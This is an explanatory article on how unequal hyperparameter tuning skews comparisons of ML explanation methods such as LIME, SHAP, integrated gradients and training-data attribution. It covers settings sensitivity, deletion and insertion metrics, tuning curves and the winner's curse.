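# Fair Tuning of Baselines in Comparisons of Explanation Methods

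## Explanation methods, their settings and their priors

An explanation method is a procedure for finding out which inputs, concepts, internal features or training examples a machine-learning model's output depends on. For a model that scores loan applications, the explanation may be a list of the applicant's details with a weight on each. For an image classifier, it is often a heatmap over the pixels. Researchers have proposed many such methods, and a paper proposing a new one usually includes a table in which it outperforms older methods on some metric.

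Suppose that in one such table a new method scores 0.74 and an old one scores 0.70, where higher is better. The researchers tried 50 settings of the new method and kept the best, but ran the old one with its default settings.

The gap of 0.04 may come from the new idea, as the paper will present it, or from extra tuning, since the best of 50 tries tends to beat a single try even when two methods are equally good. The new method may also use information that the old one lacked, such as a rule about which features usually matter, and the old method might catch up if it had the same rule. The score may favour the kind of output the new method produces. The gap may also be luck, in which case the old method would have scored higher on another sample of test cases. Several of these causes can act at once, and it is impossible to separate them from the two scores alone.

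A hyperparameter, or setting, is a value that the experimenter chooses rather than one the method fits. A prior is what a method assumes about the explanation before using any evidence from the model, for instance that only a few features matter. Some methods state the prior as a probability distribution, while others build it in through a penalty or an architecture. The strength of a prior is how much weight it has relative to the evidence. The experimenter usually chooses this strength too, so adding a prior to a method usually adds a setting to tune. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, so changing it changes every random draw that follows. An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one component of a method to measure what it contributes.

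### Where the complaint comes from

Concern about unexplained gains developed in other parts of machine learning. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed the failure to identify the sources of empirical gains among four bad habits of the field. They wrote that authors propose many tweaks at once without ablations, and that sometimes a single tweak accounts for the whole improvement. Their main example was the work of Melis and colleagues, who found that better tuning explained a series of published improvements that earlier papers had credited to new network architectures. When the models were tuned comparably, the plain LSTM, a recurrent network hardly modified since 1997, performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that peer review encourages the habit by rewarding technical novelty over careful tuning. They also cautioned that ablation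 is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it can require too much computation to be practical.

A few months later, *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) included the version of the complaint that fits the 0.74 and the 0.70. The fifth item in this half-joking list of bad practices is comparing one's own optimised model with unoptimised versions of everyone else's. In their example, a researcher runs a grid search (trying every combination from a list of values) for the new method and leaves the others on defaults. Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur considered a comparison fair only if every method got the same level of optimisation.

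*Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) supports tighter control of tuning and random variation, but argues that this focus neglects two other choices, the data and the target that a model is supposed to hit. The objection is especially strong for explanation methods, where the target is in dispute. Concern about settings applies to these methods too. *SAM* (2020), a study of attribution methods, reports that heatmaps change greatly when only a noise setting changes.

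### The methods and what there is to tune

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. It cuts an input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and makes many copies of the input with random pieces switched off. It runs the model on every copy and then fits a linear model to the outputs, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The fitted weight of each piece is the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

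Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the model under study, z is a perturbed copy, z′ is the list of pieces still present in it, and Ω is a penalty on complicated explanations. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is the kernel width.

The method already has five settings: the kernel width, the number of copies, the way of cutting up the input, the filling for a switched-off piece, and the maximum number K of pieces in the explanation. The cap K is a prior, since it assumes that few pieces matter. Ribeiro and colleagues held K constant and left other values to future work. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) gives a short implementation for images that uses 1,000 copies, a kernel width of 0.25 and a ridge penalty of 1. The penalty pulls all the weights towards zero, so it acts as a different kind of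 prior.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to those before it, taken over all possible orders of the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a regression of LIME's form recovers these values if the penalty is zero and the weights follow a particular formula, which gives the most weight to copies that keep almost none or almost all of the input. They called LIME's choices heuristic. Their version, Kernel SHAP, uses these fixed settings, so it has no kernel width or penalty to tune.

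SHAP still has settings to choose. A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a background dataset. The experimenter decides how many rows that dataset has, how to pick them, and how many feature groups to sample. The choice of background affects more than precision, because a different background distribution defines a different set of Shapley values to estimate (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used 100 background rows, a size common in SHAP's official tutorials, and at most 1,024 feature groups. Running one such configuration over 9,000 credit records took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, trying 50 settings would take 50 days, which may be part of why researchers leave old methods on their defaults.

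Hwang and colleagues also show that rerunning SHAP can change which features rank highest. For one refused loan, the top features in one run were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run with the same model and applicant, they were savings, checking-account status and credit history.

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input value moved slightly. Raw gradients make speckled heatmaps. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the gradients of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. The method has two settings, the noise level and the number of copies. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies, but they judged this by eye. They also noted that the ideal noise level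 depends on the image.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients. For each input value, the method adds up gradients along a straight line from a blank input to the real one, then multiplies the total by the change in that value. The results sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs. The number of steps along the line is easy to set, because the experimenter can add steps until the sum matches this difference; 20 to 300 are usually enough. The blank input is harder to choose because no such check exists for it.

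Concept-based attribution explains a model's output in terms of concepts that a person can name, such as stripes, rather than pixels. In one common procedure, the researcher collects images with and without stripes and trains a linear classifier to tell apart the model's internal activations on the two sets. The explanation is how much the output changes as the activations move in the direction the classifier found. The settings include the layer, both sets of images and the classifier's penalty. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a related approach, the concept bottleneck model, which maps its inputs to concepts and predicts from those.

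A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary during training, so the experimenter doesn't need to supply a list of concepts. The experimenter does choose the size of the dictionary, the layer, the amount of training data and how strongly training favours using few features at a time. This preference for few features is a prior, and the method would make little sense without it.

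Training-data attribution traces an output back to training examples by estimating how the output would differ if the model had been trained without a given example. Retraining the model without each example would take far too much computation, so most methods approximate this difference from gradients. Typical settings are which saved versions of the model to use, how far to compress the gradients, and the size of a damping constant, which keeps the calculation stable and works much like LIME's ridge penalty.

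### Two meanings of "baseline"

The word "baseline" has two meanings in this literature. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the blank input where the integration path starts, such as a black image or an all-zero text embedding. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) similarly defines it as an uninformative input for which the model's score is near zero. But Smilkov and colleagues use "baseline methods" for the other methods they compare with SmoothGrad. Choosing a better baseline can therefore mean changing a setting of one method or comparing it with a different method.

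Here "reference input" means the blank, blurred or average input that stands for missing features, and "baseline method" means an existing or simple method in a comparison. A researcher who runs integrated gradients as a baseline method has to choose a reference input as one of its settings. *IG2* (2024) reports no consensus on which reference input is best. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that an image of pure noise, like a black image, contains no objects, so either could count as blank.

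### Deletion and insertion

Scores such as 0.74 often come from a faithfulness metric, which rates how well an explanation matches what the model depends on. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two popular ones, deletion and insertion, in *RISE* (2018). For deletion, the experimenter removes features from the most important to the least, as ranked by the explanation, and records the model's output after each step. A good explanation should make the output drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For insertion, the experimenter starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, and a larger area is better. Both metrics can be adapted to other tasks by changing what is recorded. For object detection, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) tracks the similarity between the original detection and the new one instead of a class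 probability.

An invented loan model scores applications on income, savings, repayment history and age. With every feature at its reference value, the approval score is 0.1. Income adds 0.3 on its own. Savings and repayment history add 0.5, but only together. Age adds nothing, so the full application scores 0.9. The exact Shapley values are 0.30 for income, 0.25 each for savings and history, and 0 for age. One explanation ranks the features in that order, with savings ahead of history. Another ranks savings first, then income, history and age.

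| Test and ranking | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, income first | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Deletion, savings first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Insertion, income first | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.550 |
| Insertion, savings first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.475 |

The area is measured under straight lines through the five points, with the full horizontal axis scaled to length 1. The savings-first ranking scores better on deletion, because removing savings breaks the pair and immediately lowers the output by 0.5. The income-first ranking scores better on insertion, because adding savings alone doesn't raise the output. Both margins are larger than the 0.04 in the opening comparison, and this example involves no tuning or randomness.

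The same reversal occurs with real models. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which proposes its own attribution method, reports that the attribution method RISE does best on insertion and the new method does best on deletion. The paper argues for deletion because it starts near the real image, while insertion starts from a black image far from it. This argument is reasonable, but it favours the metric on which the paper's own method wins. The paper also reports that changing the size of the grid laid over the image tends to improve the result on one test and worsen it on the other, so anyone tuning the grid must first choose which test to prioritise.

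The metrics also have settings, such as the value that replaces a deleted pixel. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) reports that Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, whereas *Making Sense of Dependence* starts from black. So two papers can both report "insertion" but have run different tests. It is also unclear what a falling score means. Sundararajan and colleagues observed that the output may drop simply because the network has never seen an image with holes in it.

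### Why explanation methods are harder to tune than classifiers

To tune an image classifier, one can try each setting on held-out labelled pictures and keep the one that gets the most labels right. Explanations usually have no such labels, because nobody has a list of the pixels that a given network relied on. Alber describes the difficulty as the lack of any clear selection metric. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, go further and call automatic tuning impossible for explanations, since no single metric measures how good an explanation is overall. That seems too strong, as a computer can search for the settings with the best deletion score. But settings that are good for deletion may not be good for insertion, as the loan example shows.

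Human annotation does not supply the missing ground truth. Tětková and colleagues studied networks that detect disease and damage in barley grains, and had an annotator mark the parts of each grain that revealed the defect. For some diseases, the expert judges that the whole grain looks unhealthy, so there is no particular part to mark. With skinned grains, it was unclear whether to mark the bare patch or its edge. Even a perfect annotation would record what a person looks at, while the network may rely on other features. When a heatmap disagrees with the annotation, either the explanation method or the model may be wrong, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish the two cases.

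## How far explanation scores move when only the settings change

A gap of 0.04 between two methods' scores is hard to interpret without knowing how much one method's score varies with its settings alone. To measure this, a researcher holds the method, the model and the inputs fixed, varies one setting, and records both the explanation and its score. The two can change by very different amounts.

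### Image heatmaps

In 2020, *SAM* reported such measurements for image heatmaps, in what it called the first systematic study of its kind. It used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. The classifiers were the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a "robust" version of each, trained to ignore small changes in pixel values.

The main experiments covered SmoothGrad, LIME, sliding patch and meaningful perturbation. Sliding patch covers one square of the image at a time and records how far the class probability falls. Meaningful perturbation searches for a minimal blur that brings the probability close to zero. The researchers varied SmoothGrad's number of noisy copies from 50 to 800 and the width of the sliding patch from 5 to 53 pixels. For meaningful perturbation, they tried between 10 and 450 optimisation steps and blur radii from 5 to 30. They also ran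 LIME and meaningful perturbation with several random seeds.

They compared heatmaps by the rank correlation of the pixel values, the correlation of edge patterns, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. They measured accuracy by insertion, deletion and a localisation error, which measures how badly the heatmap misses the main object in the photograph. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50. The number after each ± is the standard deviation of an image's score as the setting varies, averaged over all images.

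| Setting varied | SSIM | Insertion | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of copies | 0.79 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.26 ± 0.11 |
| Sliding patch, width 52 to 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |
| Sliding patch, width 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.48 ± 0.15 | 0.42 ± 0.28 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.56 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.16 |
| Meaningful perturbation, random seed | 0.72 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.27 ± 0.19 |

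Changing LIME's seed altered the heatmaps more than anything else in the table, yet it moved the insertion score of a typical image by only 0.04. Large changes in patch width altered the heatmaps less but moved the insertion score by 0.15. Changing the patch width by one pixel left the heatmaps almost identical, but the localisation error still varied by about a quarter of its mean. So it is risky to judge whether a setting matters for the score by how much the heatmaps change.

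An experiment with a tennis ball shows why patch width is hard to set. When the ball was 84 pixels wide on a blank image, patches of 29 pixels or less produced empty heatmaps, because the classifier could still recognise the ball with a small part covered. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger patches marked an area bigger than the ball. The best width depends on the size of the object, which varies between photographs and which the experimenter usually doesn't know.

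Some of the instability came from the classifier. SmoothGrad's SSIM was 0.98 for the robust ResNet, against 0.79 for the standard one. Across the tested settings and all three accuracy measures, scores for standard models varied 2.4 times as much as scores for robust ones. But the robust models were less accurate. The robust ResNet labelled 56 percent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, against 76 percent for the standard one. LIME's explanations were not consistently more stable for robust models, perhaps because LIME masks whole patches of the image and these models had learned to ignore changes to individual pixels.

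*SAM* proposes sensitivity to settings as a further measure of a method's quality, but a stable heatmap can still mislead. As the number of noisy copies grew, SmoothGrad's heatmaps for the standard ResNet became up to 1.4 times more similar to the plain gradients of the robust ResNet, which is a different model.

### What averaging hides

Published comparisons usually give one average score per method, and these averages can stay steady while individual explanations change. A new LIME seed raises the scores of some images and lowers those of others, so most of the change cancels out. If the changes are independent across images, averaging over 1,735 images divides the standard deviation of 0.04 by the square root of 1,735, or about 42, which leaves about 0.001. Changing the number of superpixels, the patches into which LIME cuts an image, may instead shift most images' scores in the same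 direction, and averaging doesn't remove that shift.

The poster for *SAM* claims that varying the number of superpixels gave 130.5 times the standard deviation of varying the seed. It doesn't name the score, but the paper gives the same figure for insertion. For each value of a setting, the researchers averaged insertion over the whole dataset. They then took the standard deviation of these averages and averaged it over the four classifiers. The ratio is so large partly because averaging over the dataset removes almost all of the seed's effect, so it doesn't mean that a single explanation is 130 times more sensitive to the number of superpixels than to the seed. The paper's introduction gives a much lower figure, "up to 10×", for how much more variation some settings cause than others.

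Multiplying 0.001 by 130.5 gives a rough estimate of 0.13, which helps in comparing scores of 0.74 and 0.70. On a test set of this size, the choice of seed could hardly produce a gap of 0.04, but a different number of superpixels easily could. On 50 images, the seed's standard deviation would be about 0.006, so the choice of seed would matter more.

### SHAP and LIME on tables and time series

Distinguishing averages from single explanations resolves an apparent contradiction in recent results on SHAP. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), an engineering paper on an alternative to cement, ran Kernel SHAP with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background rows. The sizes and rankings of the attributions were very similar each time. *φ-Table* (2025) varied the number of predictions used in an overall SHAP ranking from 50 to 300 and found the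 ranking already stable at small samples. Both papers measured global importance, which averages over many predictions, so random changes in single explanations could cancel out.

Single explanations change more. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) took one test sample from each of four time-series datasets and changed the background set ten times. Kernel SHAP's importance maps varied the most of the methods compared, while the paper's own method was consistently stable. One sample per dataset is thin evidence, and its researchers had an interest in the result. Hwang and colleagues ran a broader test on four datasets and several kinds of model. They redrew the background rows five times and found that changes like those for the refused loan are widespread and occur even when the model is highly confident in its prediction.

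They also found that the usual distance between two lists of attributions can understate the problem. Suppose one run gives income 0.21 and savings 0.20, and the next swaps the two values. The Euclidean distance is only 0.014, but the most important feature has changed from income to savings.

Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP explanations agreed more closely across reruns when they replaced random background rows with a few k-means cluster centres. But the explanations could then differ sharply from those computed with the full training data, because the cluster centres form a different background distribution.

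*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports almost identical SHAP attributions across runs on two datasets, Churn and Diabetes. This may be because Kernel SHAP can evaluate every group of features when there are few features. Eight features form only 256 groups, and evaluating all of them with a fixed background would leave nothing random.

A change in an explanation is only informative if it is larger than the change from rerunning the method with nothing altered. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this rerun variation for both LIME and Kernel SHAP. He trained a random forest to predict high incomes from census data, froze it, and replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, trying six versions of the bands on the same 120 people. The bands are part of data preparation rather than a setting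 of the explanation methods, but comparing against reruns would work equally well for those settings.

Kernel SHAP's attribution to age moved beyond its noise floor in all six versions, by median factors between 2.4 and 59. LIME's did so in only two, and in the other four the apparent change was no larger than a rerun could cause. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats. Rankings changed little, with the median rank correlation with the original explanation staying above 0.979 and the top three features typically remaining the same.

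LIME's lower consistency could be due to its smaller number of model evaluations, so it doesn't show that LIME is noisier than Kernel SHAP when both use the same number. Patel used 5,000 evaluations for each LIME explanation. For each Kernel SHAP explanation, he used 1,500 feature groups with 40 background rows each, or 60,000 evaluations. If both methods were simple averages, twelve times as many evaluations would reduce the spread by a factor of about 3.5, which is within the range he observed. Patel acknowledges that he did not match the number of evaluations.

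He also had to switch off two library defaults. The LIME software sorts continuous features into quartiles by default, which would have put ages into bands in the control condition too. The SHAP software applies a feature-selection step that can set attributions to exactly zero, although the published Kernel SHAP has no such penalty. A paper that reports "default settings" may therefore have used a different method from the one originally published.

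### Concept activation vectors

Concept-based attribution also involves random sampling. In the procedure with striped images, the linear classifier finds a direction called a concept activation vector. The comparison images are usually drawn at random from the training data, so a new draw gives a slightly different vector. The full method, TCAV, computes a score, which is the share of images of a class, such as zebras, for which moving along the vector would raise the class output. A score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

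Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under mild assumptions, the variance of a concept activation vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They found the same trend in experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-text models. For each N between 10 and 300, they computed 50 vectors and measured their spread, then repeated the procedure ten times. The choice of layer, penalty, normalisation and optimiser mostly changed the amount of variance and left the 1/N trend intact. The trend is therefore robust, but the number of examples needed for a given precision still depends on the settings.

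In most of the tests, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling even as the concept vector became more precise. The score counts only whether each image's sensitivity to the concept is positive or negative, so when the true sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign. All the images share one vector, so many of these flips can happen together instead of cancelling.

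Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend putting as many random examples as possible into one run to get a stable vector, but splitting the same number of examples among several runs and averaging to get a stable score. The variance of the average falls as 1/s for s runs. With 2,000 random images, that could mean 20 runs of 100. Their analysis covers only stability, not which version of the method gives the most accurate explanations.

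### The linear datamodeling score

In training-data attribution, the settings have large effects, and studying them takes an unusual amount of computation. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first systematic large-scale study of these settings. They used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests whether an attribution method can predict how a model's output changes with its training data.

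To compute the LDS for one test example z′, the researcher draws s random subsets A₁, …, Aₛ of the training set, all of the same size. They train a new model on each subset and record its output f(z′; A) on the test example. Wang and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class as the output. The attribution method, meanwhile, has given every training example z a score τ(z′, z) for its influence on z′. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of its members. The LDS is the rank correlation between the recorded outputs and these sums:

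LDS = Spearman correlation of f(z′; Aⱼ) with Σ τ(z′, z) over z in Aⱼ, for j = 1, …, s

Suppose four subsets give outputs of 1.2, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.9, and the corresponding sums are 3.0, 1.0, 2.5 and 2.0. Ranking the subsets by their sums puts the two lowest in the right order but swaps the two highest, so the LDS is 0.8. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one about 0 on average.

Calculating an LDS takes a lot of computation because it requires retraining the model many times. Wang and colleagues used 50 independently retrained models to calculate each LDS, and they note that metrics of this kind often need hundreds or thousands. The same retrained models can be used to evaluate many settings of an attribution method, but few users have the resources to train a new set for every task.

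### A threefold change from one constant

Wang and colleagues tested three versions of influence functions, along with TracIn, TRAK and LoGra. Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example from the model's gradients and the curvature of its training loss. TracIn measures how similar the gradients of a training example and a test example are at several saved stages of training, then adds up the results. TRAK and LoGra resemble influence functions but first project the gradients into fewer dimensions. They tested these methods on a small network with handwritten digits (MNIST), a ResNet-9 with photographs (CIFAR-2), and GPT-2 with text from Wikipedia.

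For each method, they varied one or two settings over a grid built around the values proposed in the original papers, and kept the other settings at their defaults. The work took about 100 hours on four A100 GPUs, not counting retraining, much of which they avoided by reusing saved models.

The damping constant, which they call the regularisation term λ, had one of the clearest effects. An influence function computes

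τ(z′, z) = −∇f(z′)ᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇f(z′) is the gradient of the output on the test example, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. The inverse divides each direction of the gradient by its curvature plus λ. In a direction with curvature of 0.000001, the formula without λ would multiply the gradient by a million, and any noise in that direction could swamp the rest. With λ at 0.01 the factor is about 100. Too large a λ causes the opposite trouble, because it drowns out real differences in curvature.

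In the version that computes the inverse by conjugate gradients, an iterative method for solving linear equations, raising λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² tripled the LDS. This increase is far larger than the differences many papers present as progress. The default for this version was already 10⁻², so the increase is not a gain over the default. The default was 10⁻⁵ for the version that inverts H explicitly and 0 for TRAK. A researcher who used either value in the conjugate-gradient version would start with λ below 10⁻⁴.

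Good settings also failed to transfer between tasks. The attribution score can use the model from any training epoch, so the epoch is a setting too, although papers rarely treat it as one. Epoch 5 gave the best LDS on MNIST but performed poorly on CIFAR-2 with the ResNet-9. Tuning a baseline once and reusing its settings on every dataset could therefore leave it badly tuned on most of them. In some cases a later epoch gave a worse LDS, which Wang and colleagues could not explain.

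### How a tuning problem looked like a fact about TRAK

In the original TRAK experiments, the LDS fell as the projection dimension rose beyond a certain point. This was unexpected, because a higher dimension preserves more of the information in each gradient and so should give better attributions. The drop looked like a property of the dimension itself, and its cause remained an open question.

Wang and colleagues varied the dimension and λ together. At a high dimension such as 8,192, TRAK did poorly with a low λ, but with a suitably higher λ it achieved a better LDS than at lower dimensions. They attribute this to the compressed curvature matrix, which comes closer to being singular (impossible to invert) as the dimension grows. The matrix then contains more directions with almost no curvature, and dividing by those tiny values amplifies noise. Raising λ adds the damping TRAK needs to use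 the information in the extra dimensions.

When a researcher keeps λ at 0 and raises only the dimension, TRAK's score falls. This doesn't show that high dimensions are bad for TRAK, because a λ that works well at one dimension can work very badly at another. Ablations that change one component at a time have the same problem. LoGra showed a similar pattern, and its score depended more strongly on λ at higher dimensions.

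### Choosing the damping without retraining

Because the LDS takes too much computation for routine tuning, Wang and colleagues looked for a way to choose λ from a single trained model. They used a form of influence function that replaces H with the empirical Fisher matrix F, the average over the training set of each loss gradient times its transpose. In their experiments, the LDS usually rose with λ to a single peak and then fell, and they aimed to find that peak without computing the LDS across values of λ.

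They first replaced the rank correlation in the LDS with an ordinary correlation over all possible subsets, which has a derivative with respect to λ. Under several technical assumptions, this derivative is positive for small λ with high probability, so some damping should beat none. They then derived a condition that guarantees a positive derivative at any given λ. One side of the inequality depends on retrained models, but the other side needs only gradients from the existing one:

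ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ · t₃), where tₖ = ∇f(z′)ᵀ (F + λI)⁻ᵏ F ∇f(z′)

The value of ξ lies between 0 and 1. It is typically small when λ is close to zero and the curvature varies widely between directions, and it approaches 1 when λ is much larger than every eigenvalue of F. The procedure computes ξ for each candidate λ, averages it over a set of test examples, and picks the λ whose average is closest to 0.5.

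The rule was tested in six settings, from logistic regression on digits to a transformer that models piano music. The chosen λ generally gave a much better LDS than no damping, and in many cases it came close to the best value on the curve. The rule also worked for TRAK, although the derivation did not cover it. Setting λ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues of F is simpler, but no single quantile did well in every setting. The new procedure took about 10 hours on one graphics processor, again not counting the retraining needed to check the results.

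The theory does not fully justify the rule. The rule drops the side of the inequality that requires retraining, and its threshold of 0.5 is supported by its success in the same six settings. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well because ξ changes steeply around the middle, so the exact threshold seems to matter little. Wang and colleagues also concede that some of their assumptions do not always strictly hold, and that they judged success mainly by the LDS. The rule covers only λ, so comparing training epochs or projection dimensions by LDS still requires the retrained models.

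## How unequal search effort creates a gap, and what equal tuning means

The more settings a researcher tries, the higher a method's best score tends to be. We can calculate the size of this advantage using probability theory, and under modest assumptions it is larger than the gap between 0.74 and 0.70.

### The best of 50 against a single run

Suppose the two methods are equally good, and under randomly chosen settings their scores follow normal distributions with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, a single trial scores the mean, the best of 5 trials scores 1.16 standard deviations (0.023) above it, and the best of 50 scores 2.25 standard deviations (0.045) above it. A researcher who reports the best of 50 trials for the new method and a single trial for the old one should expect a gap of 0.045, even though neither method is better.

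The new method is also almost certain to get the higher best score. Among 51 independent draws from one continuous distribution, normal or not, every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so a method with 50 trials beats a method with one trial 50 times out of 51. If the old method gets 5 trials, the new one still wins 50 times out of 55.

A default setting is usually better than a random one, because the developers had some reason to pick it. If the old method's default beats a typical setting by 0.016, the expected gap falls to 0.029. But a default can be worse than a typical setting on data unlike the developers' own.

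Part of the 0.045 is a real improvement. Scores differ between trials because some settings are better than others and because a finite test set measures each setting's performance with some error. Suppose the real differences have a standard deviation of 0.016 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.012. The total variance is then 0.016² + 0.012² = 0.02², and the real differences account for 64 percent of it. If both are normally distributed, the same share of the winner's lead is real.

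| Trials | Expected lead of the best over the mean | Real gain from tuning | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.020 |

With 50 trials, 0.029 of the gap is a gain the new method got from tuning and the old method had no chance to make. Scoring the chosen setting on fresh data removes the other 0.016 but still leaves the old method 0.029 behind. Tuning both methods equally on the same test data would make the gap fair on average, but both scores would be about 0.016 too high.

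A larger test set reduces only the part of the best-of-50 gain that comes from luck. With four times as many test inputs, the errors would halve to 0.006 and the lucky part would drop to about 0.005. The real part would rise to about 0.034, because less noisy scores help a researcher pick better settings. So comparing against an untuned baseline is still unfair when the test set is large.

### Tuning curves

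Real scores are often lopsided, with many poor settings and a ceiling just above the good ones. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore estimated the expected best from the trials themselves, without assuming a normal distribution. If the researcher draws settings at random, the best of n trials is no higher than v only when all n trials are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best is then

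E[best of n] = Σ v · ( P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ )

where the sum runs over the observed scores v, and P is the share of trials at or below each score (or strictly below it).

Suppose four trials score 0.66, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.74. For n = 1 the formula gives their mean, 0.7025. For n = 2 the four scores get weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which gives 0.718. Plotting the result for each n up to the number of trials gives a tuning curve, which needs no runs beyond the trials already done. But the trials must be independent random draws, so the formula doesn't apply to tuning by hand or to a search that uses earlier results to pick the next setting.

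A tuning curve can show that the better method depends on the budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network to sort film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to 10 trials, and the network was better beyond that. Two papers that gave both methods equal budgets would have reached opposite conclusions if one used 5 trials per method and the other used 50. In another of their experiments, the best of three ways to represent words changed twice as the budget grew from under two hours to ten days.

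Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is too low on average. The formula treats the n trials as draws with replacement, so the same trial can be drawn twice, and the second draw adds nothing. Drawing without replacement removes the bias. In the example above, averaging over the six distinct pairs gives 0.723 instead of 0.718. Tang and colleagues also simulated a case with 25 trials per method in which the original estimate, averaged over many repetitions, ranked two text classifiers in the wrong order.

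Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied to this criticism in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They accepted that their estimator is biased but defended it because its values vary less from sample to sample and have a lower mean squared error. When they drew samples of 15 to 30 trials from 100 real trials of each of two classifiers, the unbiased estimator picked the worse classifier more often than theirs did. When n equals the number of trials, the unbiased estimate is the highest observed score, so this test is also evidence against the usual practice of comparing the two best scores.

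The two results are compatible because one is about the average error and the other is about how often a ranking is wrong with few trials. With 100 trials, the curves look almost the same, so the choice of estimator matters less than the number of trials.

A curve also needs a measure of uncertainty. Tang and colleagues found that the common bootstrap method, which resamples the observed trials, gives intervals that are too narrow. By n = 20, its nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about 70 percent of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) derives bands that contain the whole curve with the stated probability. The method starts with a band around F(y), the chance that a single trial scores y or less. Raising both edges to the power k gives a band for the distribution of the best score in k trials, and the median best score is the y at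 which F(y)ᵏ = 0.5.

For k = 50, this median is at the 98.6th percentile of single-trial scores. A sample of 25 trials contains almost no information about that percentile. In one of Lourie and colleagues' examples, two samples of 25 trials from the same experiment led to opposite conclusions about whether an LSTM ever beats a simpler network. But with 48 trials each, the 80 percent bands for two versions of a language model did not overlap, and the newer version was better at every budget. Lourie and colleagues tentatively suggest calling the evidence strong when the bands do not overlap, fair when each band excludes the other's estimated curve, and weak when only one band does, provided this holds over a nontrivial part of the curve.

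### The winner's curse

The best observed score tends to overstate the chosen setting's real quality, which is called the winner's curse. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) warns that a researcher who tests many settings and finds that the best one beats a baseline may only have found a lucky score. The paper shows that in most situations of interest no estimator of the best expected score is unbiased. It recommends an estimator that does not overstate that score on average, since a win over the baseline is then more convincing. Choosing a setting on one half of the data and scoring it on the other half meets this requirement, because the chosen setting's expected score can't be higher than the best setting's.

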